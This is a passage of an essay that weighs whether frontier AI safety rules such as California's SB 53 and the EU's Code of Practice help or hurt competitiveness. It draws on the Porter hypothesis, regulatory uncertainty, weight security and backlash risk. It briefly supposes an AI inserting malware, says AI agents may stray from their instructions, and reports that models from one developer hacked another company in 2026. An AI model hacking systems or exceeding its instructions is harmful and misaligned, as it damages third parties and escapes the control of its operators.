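3. They find methods that reduce pollution and also save money or improve the product.
4. These gains, called "innovation offsets", cover some or all of the cost of complying. Foreign competitors without the rule make the same discoveries later or not at all.

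One example is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for violating its wastewater permits. It spent $220,000 on a system that purified and reused its water, whereas a conventional treatment plant would have cost about $500,000. The system saved more than $115,000 a year, so it paid for itself in about two years, and the cleaner water improved the plating.

Success stories don't show how often this happens. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that it was rare. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for 1992, when pollution control cost the United States $102 billion and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion. An official estimate could easily miss gains such as better plating, but the missed gains would have to total more than $100 billion to make up the difference.

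Researchers have since split the hypothesis into three versions, which Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, review:

| Version | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Well-designed rules prompt innovation | Mostly favourable |
| Narrow | Flexible rules prompt more innovation than rules that dictate a technology | Mostly favourable |
| Strong | The innovation more than repays the cost of complying | Mixed, and often unfavourable for individual firms |

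A survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries shows how the weak version can be true while the strong one is false. Companies that faced stricter environmental rules innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, and the gains from innovation offset only part of that harm.

The benefits of stricter rules may take time to appear. In 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains by the fourth year more than made up for the loss. Ambec and colleagues knew of no other study that had followed the effect for so long.

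*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for single firms or industries, perhaps because a country also gains from the companies that sell the solutions. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, a review of 1,035 publications up to 2025, finds consistent support for the weak and narrow versions of the hypothesis, but support for the strong version depends on context.

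Frontier AI only partly fits the theory. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that reduces it can save money. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is not waste in that sense, and most customers gain nothing when a developer removes it. The theory fits loss of control better, because a business that lets an AI agent use its computers wants the agent to stay within its instructions. A method that a developer invents to satisfy a safety rule could therefore also make the agent easier to sell.

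SB 53 is flexible, as rules should be under the narrow version, but it may be too mild to prompt much invention. Porter and van der Linde thought that companies make small adjustments to meet lax rules and redesign their products only under strict ones. Meyers and de Streel add that as rules get stricter, the benefit often peaks and then falls, because companies facing very strict rules may give up and leave the market. But disclosure alone can help. The nearest parallel to California's published safety frameworks is an American law that made more than 20,000 factories report their releases of some 320 toxic chemicals. According to Porter and van der Linde, such reporting often led to improvements that no rule required.

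The innovation that a rule prompts may happen mostly at foreign companies. The EU hoped that the GDPR would create a European privacy technology industry, but Meyers and de Streel report that the United States now leads that industry. An EU safety rule could similarly prompt innovation mostly in San Francisco, where most of the researchers subject to it work. This objection is much weaker for the United States, which hosts the leading developers.

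Some of the best examples of rules that built an industry have little to do with safety. The EU required a single mobile-phone standard, GSM, which gave Nokia and Ericsson a large common market while several standards competed in the United States. Open banking rules helped European financial start-ups by loosening banks' control over customers' data. These rules coordinated companies or opened a market to newcomers, which frontier safety duties don't do.

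### Clear rules and the decision to invest

Much of the harm that people attribute to regulation may come from not knowing what the rules will be. In a review for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen found mixed evidence on whether regulation reduces innovation, but much more consistent evidence that unclear or unpredictable rules discourage investment, especially for smaller firms.

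Uncertainty about future law can delay investment, because a company can postpone an investment but often cannot undo it. Suppose a company could spend $100 million on a new AI product that would bring in $150 million under a mild law and $70 million under a strict one, and each law is equally likely. Investing now yields an average profit of $10 million. If the company waits until the law is settled and invests only if it is mild, the average profit is $25 million, so it will wait unless waiting costs more than $15 million. If it knew that the product would bring in $110 million under the law, the same average as before, it would invest at once.

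Medical devices provide some direct evidence. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study in which the first device of a new type spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones. The delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance. Some of their other evidence, such as a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, is less relevant.

This route applies to every kind of AI rule, but probably less to frontier developers than to small firms. A frontier developer that waits a year loses customers and falls behind its rivals, so waiting could easily do it more harm than good. Anthropic kept spending heavily on compute in 2026, while it was unclear what Congress or the White House would do next.

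The finding also concerns the clarity of rules, so it does not favour strict rules over lenient ones. A clear law that banned half of all new models would be worse for investment than a vague law that banned none. A firm promise never to regulate would also provide certainty, but no government can make such a promise believable. Anthropic's customers learned this in June 2026, when an administration opposed to regulation forced two of the company's models off the market.

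A more serious objection is that new AI laws have themselves created uncertainty. The EU published its Code of Practice and postponed its high-risk rules shortly before the deadlines, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act within months of its signing. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but the studies of venture capital after the GDPR found the opposite in the short run. Companies benefit from a clear rule only once they know what it means, and the first few years can be worse than having no rule.

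Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen recommend stable national laws. One national standard would probably create the least uncertainty in the United States, since a developer would have one text to follow and one regulator to ask. But Congress would have to specify exactly which state laws it was overriding, or companies would spend years waiting for courts to decide. The law would also need enough support from both parties to survive the next election.

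Certainty can conflict with the flexibility that Porter wanted, because a company that chooses its own method cannot be sure that a regulator will accept it. Meyers and de Streel suggest official guidance that works as a safe harbour, protecting companies that follow it from penalties while leaving them free to comply in another way. The EU's Code comes close to this, since companies may rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act but can also show this in other ways.

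### Keeping models out of rivals' hands

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. A security rule could therefore preserve a country's lead, even if it slowed developers slightly. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander argues that secure data centres keep out Chinese spies as well as containing dangerous AI.

Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, but a theft could hurt the country more than the company. If a theft would cost a developer $1 billion and the rest of the country another $5 billion, a security programme that makes theft ten percentage points less likely is worth $100 million to the developer and $600 million to the country as a whole. A developer that cared only about profit would refuse to pay $200 million for the programme, even though the country would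 gain from it.

Alexander calls SB 53 the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation, but its requirements are modest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and then to do what they have described. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

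The law's reporting rule protects even less against espionage. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. If Chinese spies copied a model and quietly used it to improve their own, the developer would not have to tell the state.

The EU is more specific. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, developers must decide which attackers they are defending against and take measures that include:

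- a register of every device and location where they store the weights;
- strong encryption, and limits on who can reach the weights;
- background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased weights;
- frequent simulated attacks and, where in-house expertise is inadequate, regular outside reviews.

A company may replace most of these security measures with others that achieve the same aim. The Code names insiders and non-state attackers as threats that every company must consider, but foreign governments appear only under "other expected threat actors". A developer worried about China would need to set a security goal above the Code's minimum. The Code sensibly exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, since nobody needs to steal them.

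Probably neither set of rules has changed practice much. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied already included a commitment to secure model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. A press release on the California State Senate website described SB 53 as codifying the industry's voluntary commitments. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares earlier and later versions of developers' frameworks, reports that Anthropic once promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme, while its later compliance framework describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is firmer, and California can now penalise Anthropic for failing to meet it, but it does not show that the weights are safer.

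Tougher rules would also have drawbacks. The think tank RAND doubts that self-regulation is adequate when companies are under competitive pressure, but warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. Researchers who need permission for each use of a model will work more slowly. Securing a model's weights also doesn't stop rivals from training on its answers, or employees from taking what they know to another company.

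Even so, this is the most direct way a frontier safety rule could help a country stay ahead. Privacy and application rules offer no comparable protection for weights. A related proposal, to fit chips with tags that report their location, might do more. Safety advocates want the tags for monitoring an international pause, but Alexander notes that they would also make chips harder to smuggle into China. By his figures, smuggling erodes the American lead far more than safety testing does.

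### Whether safeguards win customers

California's legislature declared in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance public trust. The commercial version of this argument is that people and businesses will buy more AI if they think it is safe.

A law can help competitiveness when buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. Ambec and colleagues give the example of green products. If customers can't tell clean goods from dirty ones, they won't pay extra for clean ones, and competition leaves only the dirty ones on sale. A trustworthy label lets the cleaner company charge more. AI buyers have a similar problem, because few can check whether a developer tested its model carefully. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about following their safety frameworks, which should make honest claims more believable.

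Meyers and de Streel argue that safety rules have helped European makers of medical and industrial equipment by giving their products a reputation for quality. Evidence from digital markets is weaker. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen mention only "small enhancements in consumer trust" from some privacy rules, and people who trust a website with their personal data do not necessarily buy more from it.

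The larger problem with the trust argument is that customers mostly want protection from harm to themselves. A hospital might pay more for a diagnostic tool that an independent body has checked, so trust is a reasonable argument for some rules on AI applications. The same hospital gains little from knowing that a chatbot will not help a stranger build a weapon. The reliability of AI agents is an exception, because a failure may harm the customer first. An experiment that offered businesses the same agent with and without an independent safety audit would test this better than a general survey about trust in AI.

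### Avoiding a backlash

Safety rules might also protect developers from harsher rules later. Alexander argues that governments overreact to disasters, as they did in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He believes even a small incident, such as an AI inserting malware that brings down a few websites, could cause a panic. He thinks a rule that halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe would probably be worth 1% of training costs.

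Whether the rule would pay for itself depends on how likely an accident is and how costly the backlash would be. If the rule cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, it would pay for itself as long as the backlash cost developers more than a fifth of a year's training budget. If it cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, the backlash would have to cost more than two years' budget. Both figures leave out harm to the victims, and preventing that harm is the main reason for the rule.

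Nuclear power shows how severe a backlash can be. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan took its reactors out of service for inspection, and from September 2013 it had none running for almost two years. Germany, which had suffered no accident, shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and closed the last three in 2023. A careful AI developer could likewise suffer from a careless competitor's mistake, so it has a selfish reason to want a rule that binds them both.

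The nuclear comparison also partly weakens the case for regulation. Japan already regulated nuclear power, and its rules did not prevent the accident. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had planned a phase-out long before 2011, so Fukushima revived an old policy. Other countries reacted less. China, for example, stopped approving new plants but resumed in 2012.

In AI, the events of 2026 support the claim that frightening news brings stricter rules. Mythos's hacking ability led a government that disliked regulation to consider testing models before release, and after a summer of incidents members of Congress proposed tougher bills. There is less evidence that light rules prevent such incidents. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models hacked another company, and it did not require OpenAI to report it. A rule requiring developers to find and fix dangerous behaviour before using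 a model would be more likely to prevent a backlash, but it would also cost them more than the disclosure laws they have found easy to accept.
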